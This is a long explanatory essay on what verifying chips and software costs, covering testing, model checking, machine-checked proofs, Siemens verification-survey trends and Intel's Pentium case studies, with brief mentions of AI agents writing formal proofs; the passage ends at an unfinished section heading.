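# The cost of verifying chips and software, and what it suggests for AI

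## What does it mean to verify a chip or a program?

Verification means checking that a chip design or a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. A specification can be as short as "this program never divides by zero" or as long as a full description of how an operating system handles every request. Engineers mainly check a system by running it on chosen inputs, having a computer search every state the system can reach, or proving mathematically that the system always meets its specification. Chip makers and developers of proved software have paid for a lot of this checking, so their costs are a natural starting point for estimating what it would cost to hold AI systems to a similar standard.

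### Having the right specification

A system can meet its specification and still disappoint the people who ordered it, because the specification left something out. Engineers use a separate word, validation, for checking that they are building the right thing.

AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression library, and proved it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reproduces one of the library's main theorems, that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original. Two functions that leave the data unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, even though they compress nothing. To exclude them, somebody has to notice the missing requirement and write it down.

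Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in their Turing Award lecture *Model Checking*, are pessimistic about whether anyone could know that the list of requirements is complete. A computer can check whether any system could satisfy a set of requirements, but the field has no agreed definition of completeness, let alone a test for it. They think an exact description is probably out of reach for any nontrivial system.

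### Testing and simulation

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Chip designers do the same before the chip exists, using a program that simulates the design. Testing a finished program also exercises the compiler and the processor, so it can expose faults in any of the three. But each run checks only one case, so engineers measure coverage, the share of lines or branches that their tests have executed at least once. Even full coverage doesn't show that a program is correct, because a line that works on one input may fail on another.

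Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2010), in *seL4*, their account of the first full correctness proof of an operating-system kernel (the core that runs with complete control of the hardware), use one line of C to show how little full coverage can mean:

`if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;`

All three variables hold whole numbers. Two tests are enough to execute every line and take both branches. Both run without trouble, but two other inputs crash the program.

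| x | y | Is x < y? | Division | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | no | 2/4 | 0 |
| 8 | 16 | yes | 8/16 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | no | −1/0 | division by zero |
| −1 | 0 | yes | −1/0 | division by zero |

Klein and colleagues mention only these two bugs, one in each branch, but there is also a rarer one. With 32-bit integers, the smallest number is −2,147,483,648, and dividing it by −1 gives a result one larger than the maximum. The C language doesn't define what happens then. The bug occurs when either x or y is −2,147,483,648 and the other is −1.

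Testing rules out faults only on the inputs tried. Two 32-bit integers can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of values, and a machine trying a billion per second would need more than 580 years to test them all. About one combination in 4.3 billion divides by zero, so random inputs will probably miss the bug for a long time. Klein and colleagues grant that a person who thinks of trying zero will find it quickly, but they worry about larger programs, where nobody can be sure of having thought of every input that could cause a fault.

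### Model checking

Model checking searches through all reachable states instead of testing chosen inputs. A state is the value of every bit in the system's memory. The engineer supplies a model of the design and a property it should have, for instance that two units never write to the same memory cell at once. The model checker starts from the initial states, finds every state that can follow in one step, and repeats this from each new state until there are no more to find. If it finds no state that violates the property, the property holds in every run of the model, however long. If it finds one, it prints the steps that lead to it. Clarke and colleagues rate these counterexamples very highly and note that some people use model checking just to get them.

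The guarantee covers only the property and the model that the engineer wrote down. A fault that violates some other property, or that exists in the chip but not in the model, goes undetected. The guarantee also requires the search to finish, but each added bit of memory can double the number of states, a problem known as state explosion. Many engineers therefore settle for bounded model checking, in which an automatic solver looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps. Clarke and colleagues cite a circuit with 9,510 latches (one-bit memory cells) in which a solver found the shortest fault, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. If the solver finds no violation, there may still be a fault that takes more steps to reach.

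For the line of C above, a solver treats "x is smaller than y, and y is zero" as a condition to satisfy and returns a pair such as x = −1, y = 0, so finding the pair does not depend on luck.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof covers all inputs at once by reasoning about them. Suppose we try to prove that the line of C never divides by zero. The first branch runs only when x is smaller than y, and it divides by y, so we have to show that y is not zero. That does not follow from x being smaller than y, so the proof fails at the division, where the bug is.

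If we also assume that x and y are both positive, neither can be zero, so the first branch can safely divide by y and the other by x. Neither can be −1, so the overflow fault can't occur either. These two short steps cover about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of inputs.

A program that is provably free of crashes may still not compute what the programmer wanted. C drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers, so for positive inputs this program returns 1 if x and y are equal and 0 otherwise. If the programmer wanted a ratio, the program is wrong for almost all inputs. Both of the harmless tests in the table return 0, so either would have revealed the error to anyone who checked the output.

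For a program of thousands of lines, nobody can keep track of such arguments on paper, so people write them in a proof assistant, a program with a small checker that accepts or rejects every step. Examples are Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). The usual goal for a whole system is functional correctness, meaning that the specification allows every behaviour of the code. Proofs of functional correctness rely heavily on invariants and refinement.

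An invariant is a condition that must hold before and after every operation of a system. For example, an operating system might keep its waiting tasks in a list where each entry points forward to the next and back to the previous one. The invariant would be that whenever one entry points forward to another, the second points back to the first. Inserting a task breaks this invariant for a moment and then restores it. If the invariant holds when the system starts and every operation preserves it, then it holds after any number of operations, so a finite proof can cover a machine that runs for years.

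Refinement is a proof that a more detailed description of a system behaves only in ways that a more abstract one allows. The abstract description of seL4 lets the kernel run any task that is ready. A more detailed description chooses the task by priority, with tasks of equal priority taking turns, and the C code implements this with queues and pointers. Klein and colleagues proved that each level refines the one above it. As a result, a large class of properties hold for the C code once people have proved them for the abstract description.

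A proof can still rest on a false assumption. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were correct. Faults can also lie in code that a proof doesn't cover. According to kirancodes.me, an AI agent tested the lean-zip library with about 105 million automatically generated inputs and found no memory fault in the proved code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the support software on which every Lean program depends, and it found a way to crash the library through its archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. The agent's tools were built to detect crashes and memory faults, so they could have missed a wrong answer.

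### Finding a proof and checking one

A computer can check a formal proof without understanding the subject, because every line has to follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. The part of Isabelle that does this checking is small, and Klein and colleagues estimate that a completely independent checker would take a few hundred lines of code.

Finding the proof is hard because many rules apply at most points, and most choices don't lead to a proof. The proof also tends to need statements that aren't in the program, such as an invariant strong enough that every operation preserves it, and someone has to think of them. No algorithm can do this for all programs. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal verification company Galois, concedes that even experts find the work slow and error-prone.

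Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, is an extreme example. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him about a year to close. The version he published in 1995 was 129 pages long. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a version in Lean, about 13 million lines long, that its Claude models had written in 11 days. The agents had a simplified form of Wiles's argument to follow, but they still had to search. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, published by Anthropic, reports that one agent abandoned its planned route to a result when another pointed out a mistake, and that the agents' reviews caught several false statements before any agent tried to prove them.

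A reader can trust the result without reading all 13 million lines, but needs to know that the theorem at the top is the right one, which axioms the proof uses, and that a sound checker accepted it. Anthropic reports that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The company has an interest in the claim, but the proof is public, and Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to do the same thing, congratulated his rivals in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

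The software around a proof checker can have faults too. Five days after Buzzard's post, the security firm Trail of Bits presented a "proof" of the same theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that one of Lean's text functions gave an empty result by its logical definition but a non-empty one when compiled. Lean could therefore derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers have since repaired the fault, which lay outside the small checker. The trick was also visible in the list of axioms that Lean prints on request, because it added a fourth axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. Anthropic's proof uses no such axiom, so it cannot have passed because of this fault.

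### How effort can grow with size

Whether any of these methods is practical for a large system depends on how the effort grows with the system's size. Growth is linear if doubling the size doubles the effort, and superlinear if it more than doubles the effort. Researchers often describe this growth with a power law, in which effort is proportional to size raised to some exponent. An exponent of 1 means linear growth, and an exponent above 1 means superlinear growth. Exponential growth is far steeper, because each added unit of size multiplies the effort by a fixed factor.

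| Growth of effort | Size × 2 | Size × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1 (linear) | × 2 | × 10 |
| Exponent 1.2 | × 2.3 | × 16 |
| Exponent 2 | × 4 | × 100 |
| Exponential (doubles with each added bit, starting from 10 bits) | × 1,024 | × 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

If the cost of verification grows as the size of the system raised to the power 1.2, a system a thousand times larger costs about four times as much per line to verify, which a rich organisation can afford. With an exponent of 2, it costs a thousand times as much per line. If the cost grows exponentially, verification becomes infeasible long before the system gets that large.

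How fast the running time of verification grows also depends on what one counts as size. Clarke and colleagues describe a model-checking algorithm whose running time is linear in the number of states. A system with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, so the running time can be exponential in the number of bits.

Small exponents are also hard to measure. If a project doubles in size, exponents of 1 and 1.2 give efforts that differ by only 15 per cent, and a more experienced team or a better tool could easily hide that difference. Telling the two exponents apart requires projects of very different sizes that were carried out in much the same way.

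## How much of a chip project goes into verification?

Verification takes a little over half the time of an average chip project, according to surveys that Mentor Graphics, a maker of chip-design software, began commissioning in 2007 and that Siemens has continued since buying the company. The share has barely changed since 2010. The average number of verification engineers on a project has more than doubled since 2007, though most of that increase came before 2014. In the 2026 survey, only 5 per cent of projects achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version of the chip could go into production.

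### How the surveys work

Mentor modelled its surveys on two that Collett International Research ran in 2002 and 2004, which covered only the United States and Canada. Far West Research ran the 2007 survey, and Wilson Research Group has run the later ones. Wilson does the fieldwork, and Siemens writes the questions and analyses the answers, according to Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024).

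Harry Foster, Siemens's chief scientist for verification, usually presents the survey results. His paper *Trends in Functional Verification* explains how he and his colleagues tried to limit bias in 2016. They drew participants from eight independent lists, left out Mentor's own customer list, and ignored participants' identities in the analysis. They also threw out random answers, such as those from people who had ticked "a" for every question. That left 1,738 participants and a margin of error of 2.36 percentage points. The margin covers only random sampling error, not errors from engineers who misremember how they spent their time or from lists that contain too many companies of one kind. The surveys also sample people rather than projects, so a chip with a team of fifty is more likely to be included than one with a team of five.

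Some participants work on IC/ASIC projects, which produce chips with a fixed circuit. Others work on FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after buying them. In the table, the number of participants includes both groups. The other columns cover IC/ASIC projects only, except that Siemens gives the 2026 results for project time and lateness for both groups combined. Most of the figures up to 2020 come from Foster's paper and slides by Foster (2020), *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*. The table shows both values where Siemens has published two for the same year. A dash means the figure is missing.

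| Survey | Participants | Project time in verification (mean) | Design engineers at peak (mean) | Verification engineers at peak (mean) | Designers' time spent on verification | Projects behind schedule | First-silicon success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 401 | 46 or 49% | 7.8 | 4.8 | 46% | – | – |
| 2010 | 314 | 56% | 8.1 | 7.6 | 51% | 66% | about 30% |
| 2012 | 527 | 56% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 53% | 67% | – |
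| 2014 | 1,886 | 56 or 57% | 10.1 | 11.0 | 47 or 53% | 61% | – |
| 2016 | 1,738 | 54 or 55% | 10.5 | 11.6 | 47% | 69% | 33% |
| 2018 | 1,205 | 53% | 10.5 | 11.0 | 46% | – | – |
| 2020 | 1,492 | 56% | 10.3 | 11.4 | 47% | 68% | – |
| 2022 | 980 | – | about 12 | about 12 | 49% | 66% | 24% |
| 2024 | 597 | – | – | – | – | – | 14.4% |
| 2026 | 604 | roughly half | – | – | – | most | 5% |

### Project time

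The average share of project time spent on verification stayed between 53 and 57 per cent in every survey from 2010 to 2020. In Siemens' *Part 8* of a series on the 2018 survey, Foster calls this remarkable, given how much larger and more complex designs had become. A constant share means that verification time grew as fast as the time spent on everything else, but it doesn't follow that verification time grew only in proportion to the size of the chip.

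The only clear rise in verification's share of chip projects came between 2007 and 2010, and its size is uncertain. Foster's 2016 paper gives the 2007 average as 46 per cent, but Siemens' *Part 5*, on the 2012 survey, gives it as 49 per cent. The median rose less than the average, from 50 per cent in 2007 to 55 per cent in 2010, according to Siemens' *Part 4*. A different firm ran the 2007 survey, so part of the rise may be due to the change of firm rather than a change in chip projects.

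Individual projects vary a lot around these averages, with some spending more than 80 per cent of their time on verification and others far less. Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2020 survey attributes the difference to reuse, because projects at the low end mostly assemble already verified blocks, while those at the high end often design a lot from scratch.

Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts verification's share of project time at roughly half. Of the 604 participants, 320 worked on IC/ASIC projects and 284 on FPGAs. The share has not necessarily fallen from the 2020 IC/ASIC average of 56 per cent, because FPGA projects tend to spend less time on verification, with an average of 51 per cent in 2020. If neither average had changed since then, the 2026 mix of participants would give about 54 per cent, which is also roughly half.

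### Engineers

In 2007, the average IC/ASIC project had 4.8 verification engineers and 7.8 design engineers at its busiest. By 2014, it had 11.0 verification engineers and 10.1 design engineers, and both numbers stayed almost level until 2020. *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, an article on the chip industry website SemiWiki, gives about 12 of each for 2022. Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2022 survey adds that five verification engineers per design engineer is not unusual for processors.

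From 2007 to 2022, the number of verification engineers grew by 6.2 per cent a year and the number of designers by 2.7 per cent. The size of the gap depends heavily on the 2007 survey, because the number of verification engineers grew by 58 per cent in the three years to 2010 and by only 50 per cent in the next ten. The number of designers grew by 27 per cent in those ten years, so verification still grew faster, but by a smaller margin.

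Comparing projects from a single year avoids this problem. In 2020, projects with fewer than a million logic gates (the basic switching circuits of a chip) had on average 5.1 designers and 4.7 verification engineers at their peak. Projects with more than 80 million gates had 16.3 designers and 17.6 verification engineers. The large chips had more than 80 times as many gates, but less than four times as many verification engineers. The ratio of verification engineers to designers was only slightly higher for the large projects, at 1.08 compared with 0.93 for the small ones. Peak staffing doesn't measure total effort, since large projects may last longer. Large chips may also reuse more blocks. Still, verification teams don't have to grow as fast as the number of gates.

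Designers also spend about half of their time on verification. The share rose until 2012 and later fell slightly, but it is unclear when it fell, because Siemens has reported two different figures for 2014. Foster's 2016 paper gives 47 per cent, while his 2020 slides reverse the split and give 53 per cent.

Debugging, which means finding out why a test failed, takes more of verification engineers' time than any other task. In 2020 it took 41 per cent. Writing tests and running simulations took 24 per cent, building the test environment 19 per cent and planning 13 per cent. Foster considers debugging a particular problem for managers because the time it takes varies so much that past projects are a poor guide to the next one.

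### Is it 70 per cent?

People in the chip industry often say that verification takes 70 per cent of a project, but nobody seems to know who said it first. When Foster wrote about the 2010 survey, he complained that every verification paper he reviewed for conferences seemed to begin with this number, and that he knew of no reliable source for it. In the verification blog post *Verification claims 70% of the chip design schedule!*, Jalan (2012) remarked that people had been repeating it for almost two decades without data. A reader, Mike Bartley, replied that he had written a conference paper about the "70% myth" in 2008.

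Jalan nevertheless thinks the 70 per cent figure has become true. He says verification took about half of the effort in the early 1990s, when designers checked small circuits themselves, and rose to 70 per cent as specialist teams took over a much larger task. He lists the many jobs these teams now do and cites results from the 2010 survey. But verification took an average of 56 per cent of project time in that survey, so his case for 70 per cent is weak, although he makes a good case that verification is a lot of work.

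The number also appears in SemiWiki's article on the 2022 survey, which says verification has taken about 70 per cent of total time since 2008. The averages that Siemens published for 2010 to 2020 are all below 58 per cent, so the writer may have misread a chart. The article also says verification engineers spend 47 per cent of their time on planning and 13 per cent on debugging, whereas Siemens reports that debugging took the most time in that survey too.

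Foster doesn't ask survey participants directly how much effort they spend on verification, because he expects them to repeat the 70 per cent figure they have read so often. He looks separately at project time, staffing and designers' time. In Siemens' *Part 6*, on the 2012 survey, he considers whether these measures add up to 70 per cent of the effort and answers "No", adding that he would find it difficult to give any figure.

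But his figures allow a rough estimate of labour. In 2020, the average project had 11.4 verification engineers and 10.3 designers. The designers spent 47 per cent of their time on verification, which is equivalent to another 4.8 people. If everyone worked on the project for the same length of time, verification took the equivalent of 16.2 of the 21.7 engineers, or 75 per cent. The same calculation gives 67 per cent for 2007 and about three quarters for every survey from 2010 to 2022 that has staffing figures.

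This is only a rough estimate. If the verification engineers worked on the project for half as long as the designers, the 2020 share would be 66 per cent. Any staff whom the survey counts in neither group would lower it further. Still, 70 per cent looks too high as a share of the schedule but reasonable as a share of the engineers' labour. People who quote the number often don't say which they mean.

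### Money

None of this gives verification's share of the cost of designing an advanced chip. Another article on the 2022 survey, from SemiWiki, argues that verification must be taking a growing share of the staffing budget, since the number of verification engineers had risen by 144 per cent and the number of designers by 50 per cent. The article dates both increases to 2014–2022, but they match the figures for 2007–2022. From 2014 to 2020, the two groups grew by about the same small amount, so there is little reason to think the split of the staffing budget changed much in those years.

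Wages are also only part of the cost. Companies pay for software licences, computers to run the simulations, and sometimes emulators, which are machines that imitate a chip much faster than ordinary simulation can. Jalan expects that verification uses far more computing time than any other part of a chip project. If so, its share of the labour could be very different from its share of the cost, which can't be calculated from the surveys' figures on time and staff.

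### Late projects and respins

About two thirds of IC/ASIC projects finish behind schedule. The share was 66 to 69 per cent in every survey from 2010 to 2022 for which the table has a figure, except in 2014, when it was 61 per cent. The 2014 figure comes from the slides for Foster's 2017 talk *Trends in Functional Verification*. For 2026, Siemens reports that most projects, including FPGA projects, were late.

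First-silicon success has changed much more. According to Jalan's summary of the 2010 survey, 45 per cent of chips needed two manufactured versions and 25 per cent needed more, so about 30 per cent worked first time. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) gives 33 per cent for 2016. The share was 24 per cent in 2022. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports 14.4 per cent for 2024 and 5 per cent for 2026.

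The success rate can fall even if engineers have not become worse at checking what a chip does, because a respin (a further manufactured version to correct faults) can also result from problems with analogue circuits, power consumption or manufacturing yield. Siemens' *Part 12* (2019) attributes the decline between 2012 and 2018 to such causes, including signals that arrive too early or too late. Over the same period, logic faults became a less common reason for respins, and more projects succeeded with their second version.

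It is also hard to tell from the surveys how much a project gains by verifying more. In 2016, projects that used more of the established verification techniques were more likely to succeed first time. But small designs were less likely to do so than large ones, and Foster notes that teams with small designs generally use fewer of these techniques. Some other difference between small and large projects could explain both the lower success rate and the use of fewer techniques.

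Engineers can reconfigure FPGAs, so fixing a fault doesn't require a respin. Siemens instead counts escapes, which are faults that reach the finished product. In 2016, 78 per cent of FPGA projects had at least one serious escape, rising to 83 per cent in 2020. Siemens reports a further rise in 2026 but doesn't claim to know the cause.

### Which comparisons survive the change in 2024?

Siemens sells verification tools, so it gains when chip makers worry about respins. Foster has cited low first-silicon success as a reason the company invested in Questa One, one of its verification products. But he has also spent years disputing the 70 per cent claim, even though it would have helped Siemens advertise its tools. A bigger problem for comparing the results over time is that Siemens changed how it finds participants.

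Until 2022, Siemens recruited survey participants from industry lists, including the members of Verification Academy, its own training site. Since 2024 it has recruited them through a sample provider and screened them for relevant experience. The questions stayed the same, but more participants now have responsibility for whole systems. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* therefore advises caution in comparing exact values across the change. The 2024 report is hard to reconcile with that paper, because it describes a random sample from several industry lists and presents 14 per cent as the lowest success rate in two decades.

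There are other signs that the participants changed. The share from India fell from 24 per cent in 2020 to 11 per cent in 2024, as Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*. Collett found processors in 52 per cent of chip designs in 2004, and the share had risen to only 74 per cent by 2022. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes them as nearly universal in 2026 and notes more participants from processor and AI accelerator projects. The industry is building more of these chips, but such a jump in four years, after such slow growth, is probably due in part to who was recruited for the survey.

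The results from 2010 to 2022 are the safest to compare. Project time was flat until 2020, verification teams grew until about 2014 and then levelled off, and about two thirds of projects were late throughout. First-silicon success fell from 33 per cent in 2016 to 24 per cent in 2022, which is too large a drop to be chance alone with samples of this size. However, the mix of countries and chips in the samples varied somewhat even in this period.

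The next drop, from 24 to 14.4 per cent, coincides with the change in recruitment, so there is no way to tell how much of it is real. Some questions in 2024 also had an unusually high share of missing answers.

The fall from 14.4 to 5 per cent is easier to interpret, because Siemens recruited in the same general way both times. If all 320 IC/ASIC participants answered, 5 per cent is only 16 people, but allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure would still be between about 3 and 8 per cent. A shift towards harder chips could also lower the overall success rate without any kind of project getting worse. But this could explain the whole fall only if some group of projects already had a success rate of 5 per cent or less in 2024. The most complex processors may have had such a rate, and comparing the same kinds of chip in both years would help show whether they did.

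## Why does checking a chip grow faster than the chip, and what holds the cost down?

The number of situations that can arise in a chip grows much faster than the chip. Each added bit of memory can double that number, and each added block can interact with the blocks already there. Verification work has grown far more slowly than the number of situations, because engineers test only a tiny sample of them, prove what they can about the riskiest parts, and leave the rest unchecked when the design goes to the factory.

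### State explosion

A circuit with 100 one-bit storage elements has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Doubling the storage elements to 200 squares the number of states, to about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Even 100 bits is very little memory. Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, points out that a program with just three 32-bit variables has 2⁹⁶ states.

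These numbers overstate the task, because most states either never occur or don't differ in any way that matters. Suppose the 100 storage elements form a ring in which exactly one holds a 1, and the 1 moves to the next element at every tick of the clock. Then only 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ states ever occur. If a circuit only passes a 64-bit number from one unit to another, all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values lead to the same behaviour, so engineers can treat them as one case. Many parts of a chip also have no effect on the property being checked. *Symbolic model checking*, part of a tutorial for the model checker SMV, counts only the storage that can affect the property, but warns that the effort still tends to grow very rapidly.

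A model checker can also describe a whole set of states with one formula instead of listing them one by one. For example, the short formula "the first element holds a 0" covers half of all states. By the early 1990s, researchers had used such formulas on designs with more than 10¹²⁰ states. *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking*, by Chan, Anderson and colleagues, therefore no longer treats the number of reachable states as the obstacle. The formulas have to stay small, and whether they do depends on the structure of the system.

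Large processors are often too big for a model checker to handle whole. Schubert, who worked at Intel, reports in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* (2003) that the company's model checkers could handle logic with hundreds of inputs and storage elements, while its processors had tens of millions of transistors by then. To prove a property of anything larger, engineers had to split the property into many smaller ones by hand, and a design change could force them to rework the split. So most of the cost of state explosion is skilled labour.

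### Interactions between blocks

Companies save a lot of design work by reusing blocks from earlier chips or buying them from other firms, but they still have to check how those blocks work with their new neighbours. Ten blocks form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while twenty form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Doubling the number of blocks therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2. Most blocks never communicate directly, which greatly reduces the number of combinations to check, but reuse doesn't reduce it further.

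Schubert gives an example from the Pentium 4, which Intel launched in 2000. Several designers had written parts of the chip that could end up waiting for each other forever. The deadlock involved a sequence of events 21 clock cycles long. Schubert thinks designers who each work on their own area have almost no chance of considering all such sequences.

Saving power adds more interactions to check. The Pentium 4 had about 350 different conditions under which it stopped the clock in idle parts of the chip, a technique called clock gating. *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (Bentley, 2001) describes how a unit may deliver its data late because part of it was switched off, or another unit may read a wire that carries no valid signal. Intel ran the same tests with clock gating on and off and compared the results cycle by cycle. A team of at most five people worked only on power and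 filed more than 200 bugs.

Intel's tests also covered interactions between units less well than single units. Engineers had listed almost 2.5 million conditions for the tests to produce within single units, and more than 250,000 involving several units. By the time the design went to the factory, the tests had produced almost 90 per cent of the conditions within single units and 75 per cent of those involving several.

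Siemens believes that such interactions have become more important since. In its account of the 2026 survey, a product can fail when firmware, power management and security features have to work together, even if every block has passed its tests and the software has started up in emulation. Different teams often check these parts separately. Siemens presents this view as an interpretation and concedes that each of the survey results behind it could have other explanations.

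### The Pentium division bug

The best-known bug to escape a chip's checks came from a single table. Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a new division method that worked in base 4, so each step produced two bits of the result instead of one. The processor chose each digit by looking up the first few bits of the divisor and remainder in a table with 2,048 entries.

The digits could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits let the method correct small mistakes. In decimal, a processor that chose 3 instead of 2 as the first digit of 29 could still get the right answer by choosing −1 next, since 30 − 1 = 29. But if the right digit is 2 and the table gives 0, the remainder becomes too large for later steps to correct.

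Five entries in the table that should have contained 2 contained 0. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from the transistors of a faulty chip and traces the fault to a mistake in the mathematics. The processor looked up each entry using a fast but approximate sum for the remainder, so it could land on the entry just below the right one. Intel's engineers had to move some of the boundaries between regions of the table to allow for this, but they also moved the upper boundary of the region of 2s, which should have stayed where it was. This left out 16 entries: the five that caused errors and 11 that happened to be harmless.

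Others have explained the bug differently. Intel said that a script had dropped some entries when it copied the table onto the chip. Robert Colwell, the architect of the Pentium Pro, wrote that engineers had shrunk the table based on a faulty proof, and that the testers had trusted the proof. *Intel's $475 million error* argues against both explanations. The missing entries fit a wrong boundary better than a copying error, and Colwell said the Pentium inherited its table from the 486, which had none. So the bug is weak evidence that relying on proofs is dangerous.

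Only about one in nine billion random divisions gave a wrong result. Intel's testers found the bug in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected later chips. In October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers. Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could persuade its engineers that they needed the accuracy. In December, after IBM had stopped shipping computers with the chip, Intel agreed to replace it for everyone, at a cost of $475 million.

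Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the bug once every 27,000 years, while IBM claimed it could happen every few days. *Intel's $475 million error* mostly agrees with Intel, since Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the bug in actual use. If so, Intel's cost came far more from customers losing confidence than from any harm caused by wrong results.

Intel was already interested in proof before the bug, but the bug had a lasting effect on its methods. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016) says Intel had helped fund academic research on suitable techniques since 1990, and formed its own research group for formal verification in early 1995. By 1998 the group had proved the whole floating-point unit of the Pentium Pro, the part that does arithmetic on fractions and very large numbers. Intel began using such proofs in product development in 1999. O'Leary also cites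 a 2003 estimate that a similar bug would by then have cost $12 billion, because Intel was selling so many more processors.

Intel also made faults cheaper to repair. The Pentium's microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor, could not be changed after manufacture. The Pentium Pro of 1995 could load a small correction to its microcode whenever the computer started. Intel had added this feature for debugging, but after the division bug it realised the feature could also repair chips in customers' hands.

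### The Pentium 4

Bentley's paper describes in unusual detail what it took to check the Pentium 4 a few years later. The chip had 42 million transistors, and its description in a hardware language was more than a million lines long. Intel began with 10 people who had checked the Pentium Pro, then hired about 40 more in 1997 and 20 in 1998, most of them new graduates. At one stage the original group spent a quarter of its effort on recruiting.

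The team simulated the design on several thousand computers, which were busy more than 90 per cent of the time. Even the faster ones simulated the full chip at only 3 to 5 clock cycles per second. The team simulated 238.4 billion cycles before manufacture. A real processor running at 1 GHz completes that many in about four minutes (Bentley writes two, but the division gives 238 seconds).

By then Intel had recorded 7,855 logic bugs. Simulation had found 5,809 of them, and people reading the code had found another 1,554. Formal verification, comparisons between different versions of the design and some minor methods accounted for the other 492. Intel also studied how the bugs had got into the design:

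| Cause | Share of bugs analysed |
|---|---|
| Typing errors, careless copying and similar slips | 12.7% |
| Miscommunication between people or teams | 11.4% |
| Faults in the planned internal organisation of the chip | 9.3% |
| Design changes whose effects elsewhere the designer overlooked | 9.3% |
| Special cases that the designer implemented wrongly | 8.0% |
| Powering down parts of the chip | 5.7% |
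| Missing or wrong documentation | 4.4% |
| Complexity, where Intel identified it as the specific cause | 3.9% |
| Storage not properly cleared or set at the start | 3.4% |
| Features defined late in the project | 2.8% |
| Faulty checks built into the design code | 2.8% |
| Designer misunderstood the task | 2.6% |
| Other causes | about 24% |

No single cause dominates. Miscommunication, overlooked effects of changes and powering down together account for 26 per cent of the bugs, and many of these arise where two parts of a chip, or the people responsible for them, have to work together. Bentley suspects that complexity contributed to more bugs than the 3.9 per cent attributed to it.

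The number of bugs rose steeply with each generation of Intel processors. According to Schubert, Intel found 800 bugs in the Pentium before manufacture, 2,240 in the Pentium Pro and 7,855 in the Pentium 4, and a rough projection for the next generation was 25,000. The Pentium 4 figure is 3.5 times the Pentium Pro figure, an increase of 250 per cent, though Bentley calls it a 350 per cent increase.

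From the Pentium to the Pentium 4, the number of bugs rose by a factor of 9.8, while the number of transistors rose by a factor of 13.5, from 3.1 million to 42 million, so the later chip had fewer bugs per transistor. This doesn't show that verification became easier, because many transistors belong to memory that repeats the same small circuit, and a team that searches harder finds more bugs. Still, the bug counts alone don't establish superlinear growth.

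### Choosing which cases to test

Engineers can run so few cycles that they have to choose them well. They usually let a program generate random tests, but restrict it to valid inputs and make it favour situations likely to cause trouble. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) explain in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that engineers list all the interesting situations they can think of and aim random tests at them, hoping to hit most of the situations they didn't think of along the way. The paper advises against choosing inputs by hand to hit one particular case, because such tests are less likely to reveal anything unexpected.

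The division bug shows how much a constraint can help. Edelman (1997) gives a new proof that every divisor at risk has six consecutive ones in positions 5 to 10. Only one random divisor in 64 has this pattern. Tests restricted to such divisors would have hit the bug about once in 140 million divisions instead of once in nine billion. But people worked out the pattern only after they knew about the bug.

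Engineers also test parts of the chip separately. A test on the whole processor gives them little control over its innermost units, because the processor breaks up instructions and reorders the pieces. Intel divided the Pentium 4 into six clusters and surrounded each with software that imitated its neighbours. These smaller models ran much faster, and the team could test them before the rest of the chip was ready. Intel found 5,809 bugs by simulation, 3,411 of them in these models. The other 2,398 appeared only in simulations of the full chip, so testing the clusters could not replace testing the whole.

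Engineers then use coverage measures to find what the tests have missed. Intel's team was surprised to find that its more than 12,000 tests of the Pentium 4's instructions exercised less than 10 per cent of the possible paths through the microcode. The test writers had avoided certain slow events, such as a request for data that is not in memory, because simulation ran at about 3 cycles per second. When the team added these events to the tests, it found several more bugs. But coverage measures count only situations that somebody has listed, and Kaivola and colleagues say the last part of almost any coverage goal is exceedingly hard to reach.

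### Emulation and equivalence checking

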